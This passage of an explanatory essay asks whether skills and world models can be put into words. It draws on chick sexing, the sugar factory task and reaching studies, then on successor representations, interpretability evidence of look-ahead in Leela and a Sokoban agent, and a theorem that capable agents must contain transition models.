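A description can also be too long or slow to use. The bicycle formula is correct, and a cyclist with some school mathematics can understand it, but they would fall before finishing the calculation. An engineer at a desk can use the same formula because they don't have to act on it so quickly.

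Finally, a skill may depend on a shared practice. Collins's example is the instruction to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people write 10, 12, 14, but someone told to keep "adding 2" could put the digit 2 on the end and write 82, 822, 8222. A further rule could forbid this, but they could misread that rule too. Thornton replies, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that an explanation doesn't need to rule out every misreading. To people who grew up with signposts, a signpost simply means "turn left". Both views imply that an outsider may have to join in the practice before the words are enough.

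### A minute of instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before they spend money on feeding them, but the sexes look alike for about a month. Professional chick sexers open the vent of a day-old chick and look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. They claim that they often have no idea how they decide (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*).

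In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to put the skill into words. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on a set of pictures. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump curved outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

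They then showed 18 pictures, half of which showed males, to 36 students and academics with no experience of chick sexing. One group spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shapes to look for. When this group judged the pictures again in a different order, its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Among sixteen people who received no instruction, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

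The novices had not become better than the professionals at sexing live chicks. The pictures mostly showed rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can vary the pressure on the bump to see its shape better. In one picture, the angle made a female's hollow bump look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong. The sheet also had no instructions for handling a chick.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. The correlation between novices and professionals in how often they got each picture right rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. The novices now found the same pictures difficult as the professionals did, which suggests that the professionals also relied on the shape of the bump.

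Professional chick sexers said that they looked for the bump but also matched chicks to remembered "types", so they may not be following a rule about shape. One of them counted 45 types for each sex. On average, they needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, and they spent much of the extra time on rare types. The rare types mattered for their income. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid 1 cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 97% of the time lost money.

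Still, much of chick sexing, a skill supposedly impossible to put into words, fitted on one sheet. Carlson could point to the right area and recognise a correct description, so he had some access to what he knew. Some professionals described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training, where they sexed live chicks and experts checked the results. Much of their knowledge was tacit only in Collins's relational sense.

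### Controlling a sugar factory

Instruction can also give people correct answers that don't help them act. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control simple computer simulations, including a sugar factory. On each turn, the player chooses how many workers to employ and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. The player isn't told the rule:

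P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t−1)

P is the output in thousands of tons and W is the number of workers in hundreds. Both run from 1 to 12, and the simulation moves any output outside that range to the nearest limit. On about two-thirds of turns, it also shifts the output up or down by one.

The target is 9,000 tons. Once the factory makes that much, 900 workers will keep it there, since 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. But the factory starts at 6,000 tons, where 900 workers produce 12,000. If the player keeps 900 workers, output alternates between 6,000 and 12,000, leaving aside the random shifts. A player can therefore try the right number of workers and conclude that it is wrong because output keeps missing the target.

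Practice made people better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk while they played, though talking without instruction had no effect. The instructions evidently contained useful information, but people needed help to apply it from turn to turn, perhaps because the description was too slow to use unaided.

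The players who improved through practice seem to have known something they couldn't report. In Berry and Broadbent's first experiment, the better controllers did worse on the questions. But Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered an explanation that needs no separate store of unspoken knowledge. The questions describe a situation and ask what the factory will do next. There are 144 combinations of output and workforce. Good players stay near the target, so they see only a few of these combinations, fewer than bad players do. A good player may fail a question about 2,000 tons and 1,100 workers because they have never been in that situation.

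Two experiments supported this explanation, though only under certain conditions. Players who were on target more often had seen fewer different combinations, and players who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. In the first experiment, 38 students played two blocks of 30 turns and saw about 20 different combinations in each. They answered 5 of the 12 questions correctly on average, with near misses counted as correct. Random guessing would have given at most 3, so they could report some knowledge. The evidence that practice helped was weaker than in the original study, because the students were on target for 7.6 turns in the first block and 9.1 in the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

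A good player may therefore resemble the trained agent, with a policy that works near the target but no transition model of the whole factory. If so, better questions wouldn't draw out such a model, because the player never learned one. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, also found little evidence of a sharp split between implicit and explicit knowledge, concluding from related studies that people have conscious access to what they learn in the sugar factory.

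### A correct strategy that stopped working

*An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006) describes a reaching experiment in which people received a short, correct instruction that was easy to follow but was not enough. Eighteen people used their wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight circles arranged in a ring, 45 degrees apart. The computer then rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees anticlockwise. After two misses, the experimenters told one group about the rotation and explained that they could cancel it by aiming at the next circle clockwise.

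The errors dropped to almost zero at once. But as people kept following the instruction, the cursor missed the target by more and more, drifting towards the circle they were aiming at.

Mazzoni and Krakauer explain this with a *forward model*, a transition model in the brain that predicts where a movement will take the cursor. When someone aims at the neighbouring circle, the forward model predicts that the cursor will go there. The cursor instead goes to the target, as the person intended, but this is 45 degrees away from the prediction. The motor system reduces this mismatch by gradually turning the movement further clockwise, which spoils the strategy.

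The experimenters checked this by telling people to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target. With the rotation still on, people missed by 19 degrees on average instead of 45, so they had already adapted to part of it. They kept making errors after the experimenters switched the rotation off and told them so. The strategy alone couldn't have caused these errors, because after aiming at the neighbouring circle without any rotation, the same people returned to normal within one movement.

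The second group faced the rotation with no strategy. Over the first 24 movements, the two groups' rates of adaptation did not differ significantly, although a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest difference. The group without a strategy had adapted more by the end.

None of the four obstacles quite covers this case, because the people understood the instruction and had time to use it. A person can understand an instruction without it affecting every process that controls what they do. Here, the people's words and intentions changed where they aimed but didn't correct the forward model, which learned only from the movements.

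Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that people adapt to rotations purely implicitly. Later work gives deliberate strategy a larger role. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* describes ordinary adaptation as a mixture of intentional re-aiming and implicit correction, which compete. In *Training Context Determines Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Motor Adaptation*, two groups trained in different ways compensated for a disturbance equally quickly and fully. When the experimenters told both groups to stop using any strategy, one kept much less of its compensation at the target both had trained on, which indicates that it had relied more on strategy there. People can therefore perform a skill equally well while relying on deliberate strategy to different degrees.

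### What a missing report can show

In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) challenged the evidence that people have separate implicit and explicit learning systems. They pointed out that "implicit learning" combines the idea of learning without awareness with the idea of learning abstract rules instead of remembering examples or fragments of them.

Suppose an experimenter uses a hidden rule to generate strings of letters, and people learn to tell these strings from others but can't state the rule. Perhaps they never learned it and only noticed that certain pairs of letters are common. If the experimenter asked about pairs, they might report everything they had used. A question can also be too insensitive to detect what people know, for example if they aren't confident enough to mention it. In either case, the experimenter would be wrong to conclude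 that their knowledge was unconscious.

Mazzoni and Krakauer reply that their experiment avoids this problem because everyone was surprised by their growing errors at the real target. People who had knowingly been reducing their errors around the neighbouring circle would not have been surprised. This reply still relies on what people said in interviews. The errors that persisted after the rotation ended are better evidence, because people made them while trying to aim straight.

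Another response is to stop defining implicit knowledge by what people fail to report. Reber (2013) traces much of the controversy to such definitions, since researchers can't prove a negative. One alternative is to define declarative memory as memory supported by a brain system centred on the medial temporal lobe, and to call all other memory nondeclarative. Reber considers this definition precise but says it gives no direct insight into how the two kinds of memory operate differently. A teacher also couldn't use it to identify which parts of a skill an expert could explain.

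If someone can't answer one open-ended question, that is weak evidence that they can't state what they know. The evidence is stronger if they also can't point to the relevant feature, predict what will happen in a new case, or recognise a correct description. Carlson passed two of these tests, although other people had to write the rule.

### Not by this person, not yet, or not at all

"This cannot be stated" can mean that *this person* can't state it. A cyclist can't give the formula for balance, but a physicist can.

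The claim that a skill cannot be put into words can mean only that no one has done so yet. The strength of the claim depends on how hard people have tried. Schools for chick sexers opened in the United States in 1934, and hatcheries had good financial reasons to train people quickly. Yet the professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed half a century later had learned without a simple diagram. Decades of successful practice are poor evidence that a skill has no useful description.

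Words can't convey anything to a person who has no knowledge to interpret them with, but this doesn't establish the strongest claim about tacit knowledge, that no one can ever state it. Polanyi held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. The number series makes this plausible, since people have to understand a rule before they can follow it. Still, someone can explain the series to a person who can count, and explain counting to a person who understands some simpler words. People can state each piece of knowledge with the help of others, even if no one can state them all at once.

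Collective knowledge is a better candidate for knowledge that words can't pass on, because social judgements depend on context in ways that no one has reduced to rules. But language models have learned from text alone to follow many social conventions of language, so a learner can acquire at least some collective knowledge without growing up in a society. This knowledge is still not explicit, because the models' weights don't contain the conventions in a form people can read.

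Chuma and colleagues propose another candidate, knowledge that is destroyed when someone makes it explicit. They distinguish it from knowledge that a new question can bring out, and compare it to Polanyi's example of a pianist who falters when he attends to his fingers. Their formal result is about a computer memory they designed. Repairing every error in it makes a path fully traceable but removes the information that ranked that path against others. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the hardware. The result doesn't establish anything about human skill. Attending to his fingers disrupts the pianist's playing, but he can still describe his fingering after he stops.

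## How an implicit model makes decisions fast

An agent that takes consequences into account can do the work of choosing an action either when it has to decide, by searching through possible futures, or in advance, by training. An implicit model is usually fast because the agent did that work in advance. Similarly, a pianist in the middle of a fast passage has no time to work out the fingering, so he uses the fingering he worked out in practice.

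### Search and a single pass

An agent that has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead has b^d sequences of actions to consider. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which makes 810,000 sequences of four moves and 729 million of six. Good search programs skip most of these sequences, but the number left still climbs steeply with depth. Momennejad and colleagues note that working through a model this way takes people a lot of time and working memory.

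A network like the trained agent's does the same number of multiplications for every input, however far off the consequences are. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) uses the word *cache* for storing the answers to certain questions in advance, so that an agent can look them up with little computation.

An agent with a model can also work backwards from the rewards and store a value for each state, so that it never evaluates the same state twice. Each round takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A laptop can easily do the two million or so steps this takes for a building with a thousand rooms and two actions, but chess has far too many positions for this method.

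### Storing expected visits

In 1993, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed storing something between a full model and a finished answer. His *successor representation* records, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from there. In symbols:

M(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ·1(s₁ = s′) + γ²·1(s₂ = s′) + … | s₀ = s ]

Each term 1(…) is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at that step and 0 otherwise, and E averages over anything left to chance. The discount γ makes later visits count for less. The six-room building doesn't need a discount because every walk soon ends. We can therefore set γ to 1, which makes M the expected number of visits. The starting room counts as a visit, as it does in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*.

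For room 1, the agent stores one visit each to rooms 1, 3 and 5, and no visits to the others. For room 2, it stores one visit each to rooms 2, 4 and 6. To get the value of a room, it multiplies the expected visits by the reward R in each room and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

If room 5 holds a reward of 10 and room 6 a reward of 1, then room 1 is worth 10 and room 2 is worth 1, so the agent in the hall goes left.

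If the agent learns that the two rewards have been swapped, the same stored visits now give room 1 a value of 1 and room 2 a value of 10, so the agent goes right the next time it is in the hall. It doesn't have to practise or trace a route.

If we put the rewards back and swap the doors instead, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5, the reward of 10 is now on the right. But the agent goes left, because its row for room 1 still contains a visit to room 5.

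It can correct the row through experience. Each time it leaves a room, it replaces that room's stored visits with one visit to the room itself plus the stored visits for the room it enters. In practice, agents usually move only part of the way towards the new numbers. On its first trip after the swap, the agent goes from room 1 to room 3 before discovering the new door, so the row for room 1 doesn't change. When it goes on to room 6, it corrects the row for room 3. The correction reaches room 1 only on the second trip. Both sides of the building then have a stored value of 1, and the agent still has to try the right door to find out where room 5 has gone.

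The stored visits come from the transition model. Let T be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy, so that T² gives the probabilities two steps ahead. The values are then R + TR + T²R + …, and *Reward Bases* gets the successor representation by taking R out of the sum:

M = I + T + T² + …

Here, I is the table that counts the starting room. Carvalho and colleagues call the successor representation a "compilation" of the transition matrix, because it replaces individual steps with their totals. The agent uses only these totals, but in this building an outsider with every row of M could recover the doors from them. For example, the row for room 3 includes room 5, but the row for room 5 doesn't include room 3, so room 3 must come first.

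The totals also depend on the policy. If the agent has always gone left, its row for the hall contains rooms 1, 3 and 5. After the rewards are swapped, this row gives the hall a value of 1, although the agent could earn 10 by going right. It still picks the correct door, because it compares rooms 1 and 2. But if it had to choose between this building and another with a reward of 5, it would choose the wrong one.

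### The same swap in people

Psychologists have run almost exactly this test, as *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes. People first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward, much like walking through rooms 1, 3 and 5 and then rooms 2, 4 and 6. Next, they see the sequences starting from the second image, with one of two changes. In one condition, the experimenters swap the rewards. In the other, they swap the third images, and each image keeps its reward. Finally, people choose which of the two first images they would rather start from. They haven't seen those images since the change, so they can't have learned the answer by trial and error.

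Different ways of storing the task lead to different predictions:

| What the learner stores | After the rewards swap | After the third images swap |
|---|---|---|
| A full transition model and the rewards | Chooses correctly | Chooses correctly |
| Expected visits and the rewards | Chooses correctly | Chooses wrongly |
| Only the value of each starting image | Chooses wrongly | Chooses wrongly |

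In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted flexibly to changed rewards but were less sensitive to a changed sequence of events, as the successor representation predicts. Neither stored values alone nor a full model that people update equally well in every part can explain this difference. Momennejad and colleagues call the behaviour "semi-flexible" and suggest a more cognitive notion of habit that includes habits of prediction as well as action. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people also have trouble when a change should alter their own policy, as in the choice between two buildings.

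Another possible explanation is that people have a full transition model but revise their beliefs about sequences more slowly than their beliefs about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, alongside the successor representation. This learner would also do better with swapped rewards, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show that people store expected visits.

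Evidence about when people plan helps a little. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* cites findings that a distracting task at the moment of choice doesn't affect how well people adjust to changed rewards, which would be surprising if they were searching through a model at that moment. But people do benefit from extra time before a decision when the change should alter their policy, so they seem to do some of their planning shortly before they choose.

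They may also do some of it between decisions, by *replaying* earlier experiences while they rest. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes a test in which 24 people played a thief who explores buildings for money. They learned a two-step route, then something changed at the second step, and the experimenters measured how much their first choice adapted. With replay, an agent can spread a correction from room 3 back to room 1 without walking there again.

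### AlphaZero's training loop

Game-playing programs can use search to find answers that they later store. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that follows the same approach. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how the training works.

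The network has two outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for each legal move, and the *value head* predicts who will win. Before each move, the program runs *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one at a time and counts how often it has tried each move. The search tries a move more often if the policy head gave that move a high probability or if the value head rates the resulting positions highly. The program then plays the move it tried most often.

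Suppose the policy head gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After 800 visits, the search has tried them 200, 560 and 40 times, because the second move led to better positions than expected. These counts are 25%, 70% and 5% of the total. Training adjusts the weights to move the policy head's probabilities towards these shares and the value head's prediction towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from a better first guess and can spend its visits on finer distinctions between moves, and its visit shares become the new targets.

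Each round turns the results of a slow search into something the network can produce in one pass, but the network doesn't learn everything the search finds. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared the engines with and without search using Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AlphaZero was rated 2470 with 400 simulated continuations per move and 1777 with the policy head alone. At that difference, the policy head should score about 2 points in 100 games against the full program. Leela's rating fell from 2858 to 2292 without search.

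Sandmann and colleagues see a similar loop in recent language models that write out their reasoning. These models search through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning then trains the successful ones back into their weights.

### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess if all the search was done before the game. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest conventional engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move.

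The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have memorised the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But its teacher solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and the network's rating against other programs was only 2299.

The network plays without search in the sense that it never explicitly considers the opponent's replies, but it evaluates one move at a time, so it needs about 30 passes to choose a move. Ruoss and colleagues say their models are too slow to be practical and would do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. A pass through a large network can take more computation than a shallow search with a small one.

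In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) adapted the transformer architecture to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting networks beat their own at a similar size with less computation. One of the new networks finds a famous long king walk that grandmaster Nigel Short once played.

We can't tell from how well a network plays whether it is planning, even when it makes a move like that, which looks planned. It may have learned from the results of search to judge very well which positions are promising, or its layers may be carrying out a search of their own. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with more layers generally did better, up to about 16 layers, even when the number of weights stayed the same. This finding fits both explanations, because extra layers would help a network recognise complicated patterns as well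 as search.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) turned off Leela's external search and looked for signs of search inside its policy network. This network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square.

The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. The square where the rook will land should affect Leela's choice of first move much more if Leela looks ahead than if it only recognises good sacrifices by their appearance.

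To find out, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the solution. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations on one square with those from the changed position. If the correct move had a probability of 50%, replacing the activations in a middle layer on the square where the third move would land would typically reduce it to 13%. Measured in log-odds, this effect was more than three times as large as the largest effect from any ordinary square.

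They also found a route by which this information could reach the first move. Networks of this type have *attention heads*, which move information between squares. Each head has a number for every pair of squares that sets how much information to move. In one head, a single number controls the flow from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero often did more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero. A simple probe on the trained Leela predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

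So Leela represents at least some future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues claim only that it looks ahead along a single line of play, in difficult positions that it gets right, whereas a search would compare several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network also considers alternative sequences, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The amount of look-ahead varies a lot from position to position.

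Sandmann and colleagues found that this look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. For each layer, they read off the move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, and the final layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, as Leela still represented the third move, and blocking it still made the correct first move less likely.

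Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The late layers seem to apply a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. When the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search that produces Leela's training targets put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles, so the training method wasn't the cause.

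On this evidence, Leela's policy network holds both compiled answers and a limited form of search, and the compiled answers sometimes override the search. The case for safety preferences is less complete than the case for look-ahead, because the researchers had to measure safety with formulas from an old version of Stockfish and ran the causal tests on only one network.

### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest example of hidden search so far comes from a simpler game, Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind designed a model-free agent that was surprisingly good at the game. Its network runs through its layers three times before each action and carries its activations over from one action to the next. The agent solves more levels when given extra time before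 its first move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent without an explicit world model as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. The routes became more accurate while the agent was made to wait for five steps.

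To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the agent's activations to indicate that it would never use the short route and would set off along the long one. When they made this change at the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from examples in which the agent replaces a route after a problem arises with it.

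In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in a closely related network. They could read the plan without probes. The network has grids of activations, one number per square, and a high number in one of the "right" grids means that a box on that square will go right. Small patterns of weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it, so that another route can take over. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

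The weights that extend a route encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a transition model. Richens and colleagues argue mathematically that capable general agents must contain such a model, but here researchers can identify the weights. The agent also needs these routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold the plan, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they cleared the other 37.

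The agent has learned to prefer short routes because its training rewarded them, but no activation in any of the grids represents a route's length. The agent chooses short routes because they connect first. As in Cummins's fault-finding program, the information is in the order in which things happen.

The agent therefore learned how to search, but it still has to run each search when it acts. It can spend longer on a difficult level, whereas Leela's policy network has to stop after 15 layers. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and in one other type of network, but they say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

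### What speed costs

Compiled answers go out of date when the world changes. Suppose a building has 500 rooms on each side, and the builders swap the last room on the left with the last room on the right. The list agent still changes only two lines. An agent that stores expected visits must correct almost a thousand rows, because every earlier room led to one of the two that moved.

How easily an implicit model adapts to a changed fact depends on where that fact is stored. The Sokoban agent can replan when walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level because its input shows the walls at each step, but the input doesn't include the rules. In Leela, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads, spread throughout the network, that follow the way knights move. If the rules of chess gave knights a different move, a programmer could change a few lines in a conventional engine, but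 Leela would probably need a lot of retraining.

An implicit model adapts poorly to a new goal when training has discarded the information that goal requires. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every position in which Stockfish had found a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether the checkmate was three moves away or five. Nothing in these labels favoured the faster win, so in winning positions their network sometimes switched between plans and could even end up with a draw. They fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated all of its top five moves as near-certain wins. The successor representation adapts to new goals much better, as long as the goal can be expressed as a reward for being in particular states.

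Fast decisions are also harder to explain. A search produces the line of play that justifies its choice, so a player who doubts a sacrifice can follow the moves to the checkmate. Leela's policy head outputs only a probability for each move. Researchers have recovered some of the future moves behind these probabilities, and others have taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, but in both cases people had to extract this information from the network. Leela's policy head can also disagree with its value head. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head preferred, and the policy head's output doesn't show why it ranked the winning move lower.

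## When an agent's behaviour reveals a world model

Researchers found the Sokoban agent's routes by looking inside its network. Someone who can only watch an agent's behaviour has less evidence, and people have long disagreed about whether good behaviour requires a world model.

Rodney Brooks, who had given up on hand-written models, argued in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perceiving and acting, without explicit representations of the world, as Richens and colleagues summarise it. A robot that turns away whenever its sensors detect a wall doesn't need a map of the walls, because it can always sense them again.

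Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had made the opposite claim in the title of a 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. Richens and colleagues object that the paper's theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this policy as a model because it links each state to an action.

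But the policy could assign the same action to every state, a problem the researcher John Wentworth discussed in 2021. If a heater set to low keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, then the rule "always low" counts as a model, although it contains no information about the weather.

Decision theory has a similar gap. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it were maximising some utility given some beliefs. Those beliefs don't have to match the world, and we might be able to fit beliefs and goals even to an agent that moves at random.

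### What the agent must be able to do

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, an outsider can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must not change over time, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The six-room building fails this last condition because its doors are one-way, but adding exits from rooms 5 and 6 back to the hall would fix this. The agent must also see the complete state of its environment and have a deterministic policy.

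The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. An outsider can string these goals into a sequence, or join sequences with "or" so that achieving any one is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence.

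Real agents sometimes fail, so the theorem allows a *failure rate* δ, measured against the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues call an agent *regret-bounded* if it meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. They assume nothing about the agent's design or training.

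### Fifty tries at a faulty door

Suppose the left door in the hall now opens on only 70% of tries. The outsider doesn't know this figure but can recover it from the agent's choices.

The outsider gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent has to commit to either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings", then try the left door 50 times, going back to the hall whenever it gets through. It succeeds if the number of times the door opens matches its choice. Each alternative starts with a different action, so the outsider can tell from the agent's first move which one it has picked.

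The agent can always get back to the hall eventually and has no time limit, so if it moves sensibly, its chance of success depends only on the door. The number of openings X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = r) = [50! / (r! (50 − r)!)] × 0.7^r × 0.3^(50−r)

Adding up these probabilities shows which alternative is better for each k:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best choice |
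|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 31.6% | 68.4% | More than 33 |
| 34 | 43.1% | 56.9% | More than 34 |
| 35 | 55.3% | 44.7% | At most 35 |
| 36 | 67.2% | 32.8% | At most 36 |

A perfect agent's choice flips at k = 35. The outsider divides 35 by the 50 tries and gets 0.70. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half from k, which gives 0.69.) The outsider can find the flip in about six questions by halving the range of k each time. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete transition model.

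These goals can also reveal the order of the rooms, which the outsider's six questions in the original building could not. An agent that has to commit to how often going forward from room 1 leads *directly* to room 3 needs information about which room comes next to do well.

### How accurate the recovered model is

In this example, each try adds two steps to the goal: taking the action at the door and getting a particular outcome. The agent's first move adds one more, so 50 tries make a goal depth of 101. Theorem 1 then limits the error in the recovered probability P̂:

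|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent at the faulty door, the error bound is √(0.42 / 100), or about 0.065, so the theorem guarantees an estimate between about 0.635 and 0.765. This is a worst-case limit, and the estimate of 0.70 is much better.

An agent with δ = 0.5 can pick the worse alternative if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. At k = 34, it could commit to "at most 34", because 43.1% is more than half of 56.9%. It can't at k = 33, because 31.6% is less than half of 68.4%. Its choice must therefore first flip between 34 and 36, which gives the outsider an estimate between 0.68 and 0.72. The theorem allows a larger error for this agent, about 0.092.

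Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, an agent might achieve goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at a depth of 1,001 the limit on the error is again 0.065. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it maintains some fixed δ below 1 on very long goals.

Rare events are harder to detect from an agent's choices. If the door opens on 1% of tries, there is a 60.5% chance that it won't open at all in 50 tries. A perfect agent then commits to "at most 0 openings", just as it would if the door never opened, so its choices at this depth don't distinguish the two cases. Testing whether the agent has learned about a rare but disastrous outcome, such as a floor that gives way once in 100 crossings, would require longer goals.

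### Agents with only immediate goals

Theorem 2 exempts *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern what happens right after their first action. Suppose such an agent has to be in room 1 at the next step and goes left. Its choice shows that left is at least as likely to work as any other action, but not how likely. The agent would go left whether left worked 90% of the time and right 20%, or left worked 2% of the time and right 1%.

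The proof uses the case in which every action has the same chance of producing each outcome. All actions are then equally good, so the agent's policy is optimal whatever that chance is. The policy therefore does not constrain any single transition probability, although it still contains information about which actions are better than others.

The either-or goals avoid this problem because both alternatives involve the same door. The agent has to compare the door's unknown probability with a number the outsider chose, whereas a myopic agent only compares one unknown probability with another.

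### Recovering a model in an experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training.

They used a simpler kind of question than the one in the proof. In the question's basic form, the agent chooses between getting an outcome n times in a row and avoiding it k times in a row. If the outcome has probability P, a perfect agent switches from one choice to the other when P^n and (1 − P)^k are about equal. Setting the two equal and solving gives an estimate of P.

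More training made the recovered models more accurate. At a goal depth of 50, their average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of training to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Longer goals also reduced the average error for the best-trained agents, from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. But longer goals can't reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have, and for the agents with 500 steps the error only fell from 0.171 to 0.155.

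The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely on some goals. Even so, the average error fell with depth at roughly the rate the theorem predicts for the worst case, so the method can work when an agent is good only on average.

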